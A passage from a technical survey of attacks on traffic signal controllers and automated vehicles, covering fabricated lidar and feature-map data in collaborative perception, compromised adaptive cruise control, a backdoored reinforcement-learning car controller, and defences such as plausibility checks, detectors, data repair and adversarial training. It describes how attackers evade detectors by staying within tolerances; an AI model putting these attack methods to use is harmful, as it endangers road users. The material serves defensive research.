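The perfectly informed controller in the last row knows the true position and speed of every vehicle, so it would ignore phantom vehicles. But it does not know what drivers intend, and true data are often not enough against a hostile driver, because a crash may be unavoidable or the policy may respond badly. Better data would therefore stop most signal attacks, while many driving attacks call for a better policy.

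### Exceptions on both sides

Some attacks on signals are physical, such as blocking the road beyond the stop line or pressing a crosswalk button with no intention of crossing. The trigger in the 2023 backdoor study of learned signals was also a real vehicle's movement.

Some attacks on driving corrupt what the victim perceives without manipulating any vehicle's motion. A sticker on a stop sign does this to a single car. Of these attacks, the ones that most resemble signal attacks target cars that rely on each other's sensors.

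### False objects in shared perception

Li and colleagues' attacker exploited cooperative perception at a signal. Cooperative perception can also help cars detect objects hidden from their own sensors, such as a car behind a lorry. Researchers usually call this use collaborative perception. Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing. Early fusion combines raw lidar points, intermediate fusion combines feature maps (the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes partway through detecting objects), and late fusion combines finished detections, each a box around an object.

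*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one participating vehicle. The vehicle has valid credentials, and the attacker has a copy of the detection network because every participant needs one. It is therefore reasonable to assume white-box access here, though that assumption is hard to justify for most signal controllers.

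To create a fake car under early fusion, the attacker calculates where the lidar's beams would have landed if a car had been there, and sends those points in place of the real ones. To hide a real car, the attacker covers it with points from a shape chosen to make the detector miss it. Under intermediate fusion, the attacker alters the feature map's values at the target's location.

An attacker at the Cologne signal has ten seconds between decisions, while one targeting a vehicle's lidar has about 100 milliseconds between scans. The victim's current scan is not available in time, so in the attack by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, the attacker prepares each falsification from the previous scan and moves it to the target's new position. For feature maps, the calculation took 89 milliseconds on average.

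The table shows how often the attack succeeded in simulated traffic, with 300 scenarios for creating objects and 300 for hiding them.

| Data that vehicles share | False object created | Real object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Hiding an object almost never works under late fusion, because the object stays in the combined result if even one honest vehicle reports it. False messages to a traffic signal are limited in the same way, since they can add vehicles but cannot cancel honest reports. Early and intermediate fusion remove this protection by mixing the attacker's data with honest data before the network detects objects.

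Zhang, Jin and colleagues used a lenient test for created objects, counting a success if the detected box overlapped the intended place at all. They counted hiding an object as a success only if no detected box overlapped it.

To test whether false detections change how a car drives, Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded data from three lidar-equipped cars at the Mcity test track and replayed two of the scenes through Baidu Apollo, an automated driving program. In one, the victim car was turning right. The attacker, more than 30 metres away, made a nonexistent car appear to cross the victim's path in 76 percent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In the other, the victim was pulling out into traffic. The attacker hid an approaching car for 45 frames, and when it reappeared in the last five, Apollo could no longer avoid a collision. The sensor data came from real cars,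 but the attacks and the collision were emulated.

A fabricated car is easy to notice if another vehicle can see that the road is empty. Later attacks therefore slightly shift the reported positions of real cars instead. In *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang and Mao (2024) shifted a neighbouring car's reported position towards the victim's lane so that the victim's software would predict a lane change and brake. The error in the predicted path rose by 201 percent, and the victim braked hard in 26 to 28 percent of test cases.

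A small shift can have this effect because prediction extends it into the future. If a car seems to move half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. A simple predictor that assumes this speed continues for two seconds would place the car 3.3 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. Real predictors also use the car's earlier path, which may reduce the error.

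In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the attacker limits the shift to half a metre per frame and plans it over three frames. The attacker repeatedly observes the traffic, predicts how it will develop and revises the plan. An older consistency check, designed for objects that appear or vanish, caught only 4.6 percent of shifts smaller than half a metre.

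The attack was much less effective on recordings of real traffic than in simulation. The falsely predicted path came dangerously close to the victim in 19 to 50 percent of simulated cases, depending on the detector and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7 to 11 percent of real recordings. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also tested the attack in the CARLA driving simulator, where the victim could react. Shifting a car into the victim's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, and shifting an approaching car away increased the risk of collision in 4 of 10.

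Attackers can also use a physical object to distort which cars a defence trusts. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed objects that lidar detects from some angles but misses from others. One design is a hollow frame with parallel panels, which lets beams through from one side and reflects them from another. A car that misses the object reports different detections from its neighbours, and a defence that penalises such differences may then reject that car's honest data. This happened in up to 88 percent of scenarios in the test datasets. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell by up to 6 percentage points. The attacker doesn't have to send messages or compromise a vehicle, but needs detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence to design the object.

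These experiments tested object detectors and the software that uses their output, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. A learned policy given the combined detections would receive the same false car, but whether it would brake depends on its training.

### Compromised vehicles in ordinary traffic

A compromised car can also disturb traffic through its own motion. The cars behind it measure that motion correctly, so the attack on them is physical even if it began in software. The harm is usually delay, as in attacks on signals, and it affects drivers the attacker did not target.

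Most of this research concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. A common model sets the car's acceleration to

k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂Δv

where s is the gap ahead, v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the car in front is moving. The gap at standstill is η, the desired time gap is τ, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds. Wang, Shang and Stern (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles*, distinguish two attacks on this rule. One adds a term to the acceleration, which changes the car's motion directly. The other leaves the rule alone but falsifies the measured gap or relative speed, for example by replacing s with (1 + δ₁)s.

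They then derive which attacks make traffic unstable, so that a light touch on the brakes grows as it passes from car to car. For a false gap, the standard stability test gives a simple condition. The attacked car does not amplify small disturbances if

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2(1 + δ₁)

If k₁ is 0.2, k₂ is 0.6 and τ is 1.5 seconds, the left side is 2.25. Without an attack the right side is 2, so disturbances shrink. If the attacker overstates every gap by 20 percent, the right side becomes 2.4 and disturbances grow. Understating the gap makes this car more stable, but also leaves more empty road in front of it. As with signals, an attacker who falsifies data in the wrong direction may improve the property he meant to damage.

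Cars on the road may already lack this stability. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites tests in which no commercially available cruise control system damped disturbances in this way. The paper studies a cruder attack, in which compromised cars slow down briefly at random. The attacker needs access to the cars' software, perhaps through a supplier, but does not need to know how their cruise control works.

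In a simulation of a busy American freeway with human and automated drivers, this attack reduced average speed by more than 7 percent in moderate congestion and reduced the road's capacity by up to 3 percent in dense traffic. Gunter and colleagues also trained a detector on GPS traces from normal driving. It identified stronger attacks but could not distinguish the cars compromised by this one from ordinary cars. They then carried out the braking on a commercially available car, and two common methods of monitoring its internal network missed the false commands. The test on one car confirms that the commands work, but the effect on traffic has been shown only in simulation.

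A 7 percent loss of speed is small compared with the increases in delay at attacked intersections, but it affects every driver on the freeway. Stern notes in *Cybersecurity for Mixed-autonomy Traffic* (2023) that it may not be obvious which vehicle caused the congestion. By the time a wave of braking is large enough to notice, it may be far behind the car that started it.

Collisions can spread too. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, modelled pile-ups in which compromised cars show their brake lights late. The brake light is a report to the driver behind, so delaying it resembles a false-report attack. His model estimates the number of cars that crash as

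λ < (v² / 2μg) / (b − vt)

where v is the speed, μ the tyre friction, g the acceleration due to gravity, b the gap between cars and t the drivers' reaction time. At 130 km/h with a two-second gap, a normal reaction time of 1.5 seconds gives about five cars. A further 0.4 seconds raises this to about 26, because the drivers use up nearly the whole gap before they brake. But the model applies the delay to every car in the line, so one car with slow brake lights would do much less.

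Vehicles can also delay others through their choice of route, without braking or misreporting anything. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) describes simulated vehicles that used reinforcement learning to choose routes. In the malicious version, they were rewarded for increasing human drivers' travel times. They often took the longest route, since their reward did not count their own delay. Some human drivers lost time, while others were unaffected or arrived sooner.

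### Attacks on learned congestion control

Researchers have also trained automated vehicles to reduce congestion. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a small share of such vehicles could smooth stop-and-go waves on a highway. These waves form when drivers brake slightly too hard and the drivers behind them brake harder still. Such a controller belongs to both fields because it drives a car in order to manage traffic.

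In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a learned controller that drives one car on a simulated 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. The controller observes its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Without an attack, it removed the stop-and-go waves in about 50 seconds.

The attacker retrains the controller on a mixture of normal data and planted examples. The controller then behaves normally until the car ahead produces a particular combination of speed and gap. One trigger made it brake and then accelerate, which brought back the stop-and-go waves. Another made it accelerate into the car ahead, so that the attacker could claim on the insurance. This second attack caused a crash in all 20 simulated runs. Without the trigger, the retrained controller's total reward was within 1 percent of the original's.

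The lead driver's motion was real and the controller observed it accurately, but the motion alone did no harm, since an unaltered controller in the same situation braked and avoided the crash. It had ample room. Braking at about 0.7 metres per second squared would have been enough if the lead car had kept its speed, and it braked at nearly 3. The experiment demonstrates the danger of corrupted training. It provides little evidence of how well a hostile driver could mislead a controller trained without tampering, because Wang, Sarkar and colleagues chose their triggers for the corrupted controller and did not search for movements that would defeat the unaltered one.

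### Methods that could transfer between the fields

Signal researchers could ask, as driving researchers do, whether a better controller would have avoided the harm. They could run a well-designed signal with true data through the same attack, use its delay as a benchmark, and attribute only the delay beyond that to the victim's policy. For phantom vehicles, the benchmark is close to the delay without an attack. For a blocked lane, it would separate the delay that any signal would suffer from the delay that a poor policy adds.

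Driving researchers could use a simple baseline like the one that showed how little training added to the attack in Cologne. For example, Sharif and Marijan's T-junction experiment could easily have included a car that brakes at random, as in Gunter and colleagues' study.

Learned or optimised attacks are most useful when the attacker has many choices and the harmful one is not obvious. The Cologne attacker could only raise two numbers. A feature map in collaborative perception has about 140,000 locations, and there the choice of method matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and Mao's attack moved a detected car close to the intended place in 75 to 94 percent of simulated cases, compared with 9 to 15 percent for an adapted version of the 2023 method. A hostile driver has few controls but must time them to the victim's reactions, so training may help more than it did in Cologne.

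Limits on the attacker's knowledge should also apply to attacks on driving. Zhang, Jin and colleagues do not let the attacker use data that have not yet arrived. The same rule would exclude the repeated attempts at the same driving scene in *KG-ASG*.

### Real vehicles and learned signals

Saleh and colleagues, Stern and Kiani, Qu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all gave learned signals false data. Their experiments don't show whether real vehicles could mislead a signal trained without tampering by driving differently while reporting the truth. The closest results, from the ring road and the 2023 signal study, both depend on a planted backdoor.

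An attacker might be able to mislead a traffic signal by actually driving, without sending false data. Chen and colleagues' attacker exploited I-SIG's queue estimate by falsely reporting that it was stopped far back in a lane, but a driver who really stopped there would send the same message truthfully. A learned signal controller that received such estimates would have the same weakness. If it counted every vehicle directly, each car would add only one to the count, so imitating ten phantom vehicles in each of two lanes would take 20 real cars.

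An experiment could replace the phantoms in the Cologne simulation with a few vehicles whose drivers an attacker has trained. These drivers could choose their speeds, lanes and stopping places but could not falsify reports. The experiment should also run the same number of vehicles driving normally, because extra traffic causes delay by itself, and a car parked in a lane, because a car can block traffic without any training. If the trained drivers caused more delay than either, the signal would have a weakness that a check for false reports could not detect, since every report would be true.

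## Checking and repairing the data a controller receives

Most published attacks on traffic signals depend on false data, so a road authority may be able to stop them without changing the controller. It can reject messages from senders without valid credentials, compare the rest with other evidence, and replace suspicious data before the policy uses them. These measures don't help against a vehicle that really blocks a lane, because the reports about it are true.

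### Message certificates

A connected vehicle signs each message with a private key, a secret number stored in its onboard unit. The roadside unit checks the signature with the matching public key from the vehicle's certificate. A trusted authority issues and signs the certificate, so someone with only a radio cannot create a valid one. If someone changes a message in transit or signs it with the wrong key, the check fails.

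A valid signature shows only that the sender had the key and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. Someone who controls the onboard unit can change the vehicle's reported position before the unit signs the message, so the roadside unit receives a false position with a valid signature. Chen and colleagues' attack on I-SIG relied on this.

Certificates make it harder to invent many vehicles, because each one needs a certified identity. However, a permanent identity would let anyone with a receiver track a driver, so designers usually give each vehicle a supply of short-lived certificates. If several of these are valid at once, one compromised vehicle could pose as several vehicles. In *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems*, Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq (2020) cite a result from computer network research that no system can completely detect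 and remove fake identities without a central trusted authority. They doubt that such an authority is always feasible for vehicles.

Even a well-run authority can withdraw a certificate only after someone notices that its owner is sending false data. Engineers call identifying such senders misbehaviour detection, and it requires checking the content of their messages.

### Plausibility checks

Suppose a northern lane in the Cologne simulation holds two vehicles. In the next ten seconds a third arrives and the attacker adds ten phantom vehicles, so the controller receives a count of thirteen.

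The simplest checks use physical limits. Vehicles in one lane are at least about two seconds apart, so no more than five can join a queue in ten seconds, and a rise of eleven in that time is impossible. The queue must also fit in the lane, and thirteen vehicles take up 85 metres at the spacing I-SIG assumes. If each phantom vehicle has its own identity, the software can also check whether its approach speed and braking rate were possible and whether it drove through another vehicle.

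Pavement loops allow a stricter check. With one loop at the start of the lane and another at the stop line, the software can keep its own count:

queue now = queue before + arrivals − departures

The loop detectors give a queue of 2 + 1 − 0, or three vehicles, but the reported queue is thirteen. The software has to compare the totals as well as the changes, because once the ten phantom vehicles are in the reported queue, they are counted both before and after each interval and cancel out when it calculates the change.

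The loop detector at the stop line can also help reveal phantom vehicles while the light is green. If thirteen vehicles are queued, about five should cross the line in ten seconds. If only three cross, either the others do not exist or something is blocking the road. In both cases, a longer green would help less than it would with thirteen real vehicles and a clear road.

Data from neighbouring intersections can also help show whether reported vehicles are real, since most vehicles on an approach have just passed through the signal upstream. If eleven vehicles are reported in a lane but the upstream signal released only one towards it, the other ten did not come from there. They could have come from a car park or a side street, so this check works best on roads with few entrances.

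| Check | Result when ten phantoms appear at once | What an adaptive attacker would do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Passes if the attacker has enough valid identities or controls a device that reports the total | Compromise genuine equipment |
| Lane length | Passes if the lane is at least 85 metres long | Stay within the lane's capacity |
| Growth of the queue | Fails: the count rises by eleven, and the limit is five | Add four phantoms per interval and reach ten in 30 seconds |
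| Pavement loops | Fails: the loops count three vehicles | Stay within the loops' margin of error, or falsify the loops too |
| Upstream intersection | Fails: ten vehicles have no origin | Falsify the upstream counts too |

The motion checks restrict an attacker without stopping him, as Feng and colleagues' Mcity tests showed.

Loops sometimes miss a vehicle or count one twice, so the software has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker who knows the tolerance can falsify counts up to that limit. In the earlier two-queue example, three phantom vehicles instead of ten would raise the average number of waiting vehicles from 6 to only 6.8. Two phantoms change none of the signal's decisions, so they cause no delay. A check can therefore be useful even if it never catches the attacker, because he has to keep the attack small to avoid detection. But a trained network might react more strongly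 to two extra vehicles than the simple rule in that example does, and small errors in several lanes could add up.

### Detecting slow and replayed attacks

Dasgupta and colleagues tested a detector against phantom vehicles that an attacker adds gradually. They trained a neural network to predict the number of vehicles on the eastbound approach each second from recent counts and waiting times there. The detector raised an alarm if the reported number differed from the prediction by more than three vehicles. They set this threshold by rounding up the network's largest error in normal traffic.

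The attack began 400 seconds into the simulation, and the error first crossed the threshold at about 1,750 seconds, more than 22 minutes later. The network based its predictions on counts that already included the phantom vehicles, so the predictions followed the false counts. Dasgupta and colleagues then added counts and waiting times from the intersection upstream. With these, the error crossed the threshold when the number of vehicles surged.

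This supports using data from neighbouring intersections, but the evidence is limited. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot falsify the upstream data, and they give no detection or false-alarm rate. They set the threshold from only 12 minutes of normal traffic, which is too little to show how often the detector would raise a false alarm in an ordinary week.

Stern has proposed that intersections share their counts, but the Minnesota simulation did not include this defence. The attacker in that simulation falsified data at all four intersections, so some of the shared counts would also have been false.

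Oza, Foruhandeh and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Traffic Lights*, studied a replay attack, in which the attacker records genuine sensor data and sends them again later. Limits on what is physically possible are of little use here, because every replayed reading really occurred. The simulated signal adjusts each green according to a loop's occupancy, which is the fraction of time that a vehicle is over it:

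new green = old green × (1 + f × change in occupancy)

If f is 0.7 and a replayed reading makes occupancy appear to fall from 0.5 to 0.3, a 30-second green shrinks to 25.8 seconds. Repeated replays of low readings keep shortening the approach's green time while its real queue grows.

An existing detector, which compared the readings with a model of the traffic, missed the attack once the power of the measurement noise exceeded 0.394 percent of the signal power. Oza and colleagues raise an alarm when occupancy changes too much between consecutive readings. They show that the attack causes a visible spike on one approach, but they give no detection or false-alarm rate and leave attackers who try to evade the detector to future work. Such an attacker could replay two drops in occupancy of 0.1 each instead of one of 0.2, and the green would still shrink to 25.9 seconds.

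### Detecting attacks from their effect on traffic

A detector can also look for changes in the traffic itself. Laszka and colleagues simulated an intersection with loops that counted vehicles every 15 seconds on every road in and out. They trained a Gaussian process, which models typical values and how they vary together, on a month of normal traffic. The model estimated how likely new counts were in normal conditions, and an unlikely set raised an alarm.

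The attacker in this experiment changed the signal's schedule by 4.4 percent, or about four seconds in a 90-second cycle. The detector found the change after roughly an hour and raised no false alarms in a second month of normal traffic. It found larger changes sooner, but they still held up more vehicles in total before detection, so the attacker gained nothing by making smaller changes that took longer to detect.

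The test was easier than a real street would be. Vehicles arrived at the same average rate all month, without rush hours or roadworks, and the normal schedule was fixed. A learned signal constantly varies its green times, which would make a four-second change much harder to find. The attacker also changed the schedule directly and left the loop data accurate. A false-report attack could have an effect large enough to detect, such as the extra green time for the northern approach in Cologne, but the attack detector would need data that the attacker could not falsify.

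Greater sensitivity shortens the delay before detection but causes more false alarms, which staff have to investigate. Laszka and colleagues therefore define the operator's loss as

loss = harm from the attack + Σᵢ DᵢC

where Dᵢ is the rate of false alarms at intersection i and C is the cost of investigating one. The operator sets the sensitivity of each detector, and the attacker, who knows the settings, then picks the most harmful attack. In simulated networks based on four-by-four grids, where the attacker could take over two intersections, the best individual settings produced much lower losses than the best single setting for all detectors. They caused slightly more false alarms but greatly reduced the harm from the attack.

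Results are weaker when the detector has to decide quickly. In *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows*, Zhou, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) simulated the traffic signals of Daytona Beach, Florida, and randomly turned the lights at the busiest intersection all green or all red for an hour. Their best neural network correctly classified 81.48 percent of the test cases using ten seconds of traffic data, although the abstract gives 85 percent. With 20 seconds of data, accuracy fell to 78.41 percent. The longest time any vehicle stood still and the length of the jam were among the most useful clues.

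Accuracy can be misleading here because one class was far more common than the other, so a rule that always gave the more common answer could also score well. For the simpler methods in the study, the reported recall matches the accuracy almost exactly. This happens when recall is averaged over normal and attacked periods, weighted by the number of each, and such an average does not measure the share of attacks caught. The attack was also unusually crude, since the malfunction management unit in most real cabinets would not allow green on all sides.

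False alarms are a serious problem even for a good detector because the controller makes decisions so often. A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 86 false alarms a day at one intersection.

Sequential detectors reduce this problem by adding up evidence over time. A simple version takes the amount by which each count exceeds its prediction, subtracts an allowance of one vehicle, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. If the alarm goes off at eight, a single excess of five vehicles does not trigger it, but a steady excess of three does after four intervals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense in Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Zhang and Chuah, 2021) tested several sequential detectors on learned signal controllers under white-box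 and black-box attacks. An ensemble detector performed best against all the attacks. But an attacker who knows the allowance can stay within it, and in the simple version a steady excess of one vehicle never raises an alarm.

### Limiting the harm without an alarm

An attacker can also avoid detection by spreading fake vehicles over several intersections, so that no single intersection receives a suspicious number. Al Mallah and colleagues call this a coordinated Sybil attack. Their defence gives different weights to the data from different intersections whenever an attack is possible, even if no detector has found one. It sets the weights by treating the problem as a game against an attacker who wants to cause as much delay as possible.

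An example with invented numbers shows why the signals choose at random. Suppose an attacker can inflate the reported queue on approach N or approach E, and the controller can discount the reports from one of them. If the controller discounts the attacked approach, the attack adds 2 minutes of delay. If it discounts the other approach, an attack on N adds 10 minutes and an attack on E adds 6. A controller that always discounts N can therefore expect an attack on E, which adds 6 minutes, and one that always discounts E can expect an attack on N, which adds 10.

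If the controller instead discounts N with probability q, the expected delay is

- 10 − 8q minutes for an attack on N
- 2 + 4q minutes for an attack on E

These are equal when q is 2/3, so the expected delay is about 4.7 minutes whichever approach the attacker picks. No other value of q gives a lower worst case.

Al Mallah and colleagues added their defence to a group of reinforcement-learning signal controllers and tested it with traffic data from Montréal. The defence reduced the time vehicles lost at attacked intersections by about 48.9 percent. As with a robust MDP, the calculation covers only the attacks in the model, and an attacker with other options could do more harm. Discounting genuine reports also makes the signals less efficient when nobody is attacking. This matters because Al Mallah and colleagues suggest using the defence as the default wherever attacks are likely.

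### Rebuilding the traffic state

After a detector finds false data, the controller still needs usable traffic data to act on. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a repair program between the sensors and the controller. The program estimates the true traffic state and passes the estimate to the controller's policy, without changing the policy itself.

MDRC uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. During training, the software takes a clean traffic state x and mixes it with random noise ε:

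noisy state = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy state, recent states and the signal's last action. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean state. For example, if a is 0.64, a clean value of 5 and noise of 1 give 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 4.6. A correct prediction recovers (4.6 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 5, while a prediction of 0.5 gives about 5.4. MDRC makes this correction in a series of steps. When sensors fail, it keeps the readings that arrived and generates missing values that fit those readings.

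Li and colleagues compared MDRC mainly with RobustLight, a diffusion-based defence that several of the same researchers published in 2025. RobustLight needs a separate model for each city, whereas MDRC learns from several cities at once, and engineers can adapt it to a new one with as few as 50 or 100 samples. MDRC is also much faster. In one Hangzhou simulation, it filled in missing data in less than 0.08 seconds, compared with about 1.1 seconds for RobustLight.

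The main tests used simulated traffic based on data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. When sensors failed, travel time was on average 12.75 percent lower with MDRC than with RobustLight. When the data contained random noise, or noise that an attacker had chosen by querying the policy, it was on average 6.77 percent lower, apparently also compared with RobustLight. The gains over undefended signals were often much larger. In a few cases, though, repairing the data led to longer travel times than leaving it corrupted. With strong random noise in one Hangzhou data set, the average travel time under MaxPressure, a rule-based controller, was 366 seconds without repair and 374 with it.

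A comparison with a fixed-time plan, which needs no sensors, is more useful to a city. Li and colleagues simulated the loss of one or two of the four directional sensors, using three controllers and five data sets from Jinan and Hangzhou. The table shows how many of the 15 combinations of controller and data set had a shorter average travel time than fixed-time control.

| Sensors lost | No repair | RobustLight | MDRC |
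|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Two of four | 0 | 2 | 9 |

With two sensors lost, every controller using unrepaired data did worse than the fixed-time plan. This included MaxPressure, which does not learn, so the problem was not limited to learned controllers. Repairing the data with MDRC made it useful in most cases, but the fixed-time plan still did better in 6 of the 15.

### What MDRC needs from a detector

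MDRC does not detect attacks. It assumes that a separate detector has already found the data unreliable, and in the main experiments Li and colleagues applied it directly to corrupted data. In a further test, half the sensor channels failed and the detector identified only some of them. The repair helped less as the detector missed more:

| | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 704 s | 667 s |
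| Detector finds 60% of failed channels | 485 s | 585 s |
| Detector finds 80% of failed channels | 386 s | 536 s |
| Fixed-time plan, from the main tests | 428 s | 496 s |

The figures are average travel times, and the Hangzhou results are for MDRC after adaptation to that city. Repair beat the fixed-time plan only in Jinan with the better detector. Each result with missed channels comes from three runs. The detector never raised a false alarm in this test, so the results do not show how MDRC affects accurate data.

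The experiments also did not include a phantom queue. Phantom vehicles raise the counts in the same lanes at every step, whereas random noise raises a count about as often as it lowers it, and the noise chosen by the simulated attacker stayed within a fixed limit. Because MDRC relies partly on recent states, it might treat a slowly growing phantom queue as ordinary congestion, as Dasgupta and colleagues' first detector did.

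Discarding every report from the suspicious approach and having MDRC fill the gap might work better. The attack would then amount to the loss of one sensor in four, a condition in which MDRC beat fixed-time control in all 15 combinations. This would depend on the detector identifying the right approach.

Li and colleagues also tested the system outside simulation. They took an hour of measurements from a real intersection and removed half of the twelve detector channels, and MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern. They then ran a signal-control system with four roadside radars and a commercial controller for 9.16 hours. Decisions were available in 99.79 percent of the one-second cycles, and none fell outside the signal's permitted plan. MDRC, timed separately, took about 28 milliseconds per decision, and the rest of the process took about 10. The run is good evidence that the repair is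 fast enough for a real signal, but they report no attack during it, so it does not show that the repair would protect a signal from one.

### Falling back to fixed-time control

If the data are too unreliable to repair, the signal can stop using them and switch to a fixed-time plan. False reports then have no effect, but drivers lose the benefit of adaptive control. In Cologne, switching would have delayed the average driver more than any of the realizable attacks did. Switching would make more sense at an intersection with a better fixed-time plan, or during an attack that caused more delay.

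False alarms make falling back even less attractive. Let L be the average wait under the learned controller in normal conditions, A the wait under attack and F the wait with fixed timing. If an alarm is genuine with probability p, falling back reduces the expected wait only when

pA + (1 − p)L > F

The most damaging attack in the Cologne study, which could change all sixteen inputs freely, raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds. With L at 5.3 and F at 38.9, falling back would reduce the average wait only if more than about two in three alarms were genuine (p > 0.66). For the attacks that an outsider could carry out, A was below F, so falling back would not have reduced the wait even if every alarm had been genuine.

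An attacker who wants to cause delay could therefore try to trigger the fallback by sending obviously false reports, such as fifty vehicles in a lane with room for twenty. If the signal switched to its fixed-time plan for half an hour after each alarm, two short bursts of false messages an hour would keep it on that plan. An intruder could abuse the malfunction management unit's safe state in the same way.

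Automated vehicles have no equivalent of a fixed-time plan to fall back on. A robotaxi that flags its data as unreliable may have to slow down or stop, which may be all an attacker wants.

A signal can make it harder for an attacker to trigger its fallback mode by discarding impossible reports without changing its mode of control. It could switch only when independent sensors also show that real queues are growing. It could also keep using data that is still considered reliable, for example by running actuated control from the pavement loops alone. After an alarm, Oza and colleagues' signal divides the cycle in proportion to the measured flow of arriving traffic. With a 90-second cycle and flows of 700 and 300 vehicles an hour, the two roads would get 63 and 27 seconds, ignoring time lost between greens. This fallback still responds to demand, but it assumes that the flow measurements are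 secure, so an attacker who can falsify them can continue the attack after the alarm.

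## Training controllers to withstand hostile conditions

The policy itself has to cope with real events, such as a driver cutting in or a lorry blocking a lane. Engineers can prepare it by staging attacks during training, a method called adversarial training. In the best simulated results, this has cut the crash rates of driving policies under attack by about half or more. The gains tend to be smaller against unfamiliar attacks, and some policies drive worse in ordinary traffic afterwards.

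### Taking turns with an attacker

Most of this work builds on a method that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. It uses two neural networks, one for the controller and one for an attacker, and trains them in turn:

1. Fix the attacker's policy. Run the controller against it many times and adjust the controller to raise its reward.
2. Fix the controller's policy. Run the two again and adjust the attacker, whose reward is the negative of the controller's.
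3. Repeat both steps until the policies settle.

The aim is to

maximise over π the minimum over ν of R(π, ν)

where π is the controller's policy, ν is the attacker's, and R is the controller's expected total reward when the two meet. The formula resembles the one for robust MDPs, but a trained attacker takes the place of an exact search for the worst case, so the finished policy comes with no guarantee.

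Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The attacker could push at chosen points, such as the foot of a hopping robot. The maximum force allowed set the strength of the attack, and a maximum of zero would have amounted to ordinary training.

When nobody pushed the robots, the best policies trained against an attacker earned 7 to 8 percent more reward than ordinary training in two tasks, and about the same in the other three. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues then froze each controller and trained a new attacker against it, and the adversarially trained controllers again did better. But the new attackers resembled those from training, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

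### Why the training can fail

Training the controller and the attacker in turns does not always lead to a better policy. In the earlier example of a signal that can discount the reports from approach N or approach E, the best defence was to choose between them at random. Suppose the signal learns to discount N. The attacker then learns to attack E, so the signal learns to discount E, the attacker goes back to N, and this cycle could continue forever.

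If training stops just after the signal's turn to train, the attack appears to add only 2 minutes of delay. An attacker who then trains against the finished policy can raise the delay to 6 or 10 minutes, depending on which approach the signal discounts. A low crash rate against the last attacker from training is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust.

With neural networks, the balance point between the two sides is much harder to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) says the search may be prohibitively hard because the reward changes so irregularly with the networks' parameters. *UACER* (2025) attributes part of the training instability to updating the two sides in alternation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, cite evidence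 that the method can have trouble converging even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory.

A controller can also overfit to one attacker, which Pinto and colleagues warn would happen if the attacker never changed. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier describe a remedy called fictitious self-play, in which the attacker sometimes uses its latest strategy and sometimes an average of its earlier ones. The signal in the example would then face attacks on both approaches, so guarding only one would no longer appear to work.

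An attacker that is too strong teaches the controller nothing. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that when the attacker took part from the start, the controller could not earn any reward, so the controller first trained alone. Wu and colleagues instead discourage the attacker from making a bad situation worse. Its reward is

−(r + D)

where r is the controller's reward and D measures how much danger the controller is in, such as how far a walking robot's body has sunk. Suppose a hard push would cut r from 1.0 to 0.2 but raise D from 0 to 1.5. The attacker's reward would fall from −1.0 to −1.7, so it is better off not pushing. In five runs with a simulated walker, this produced higher and more consistent rewards than an attacker that ignored the danger. An attacker that pushed harder when the walker was already unstable made training much less stable.

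In driving, impossible situations can also make a policy too cautious, according to Mei and colleagues. If every action ends in the same crash, the penalty gives the policy no information about when to brake or steer. An overly cautious car might, for example, never enter a busy junction, and so fail to get its passengers across.

### Driving against attackers that respond

Researchers can train a driving policy on a fixed set of hostile scenes or let the attacks change as the policy improves. *Adv-BMT* (2025) calls these open-loop and closed-loop training. Its fixed scenes use the attacked vehicle's recorded path, while its closed-loop attacker responds to the policy's recent driving. The training set contains one collision scene for every ordinary one, so the policy keeps practising normal driving.

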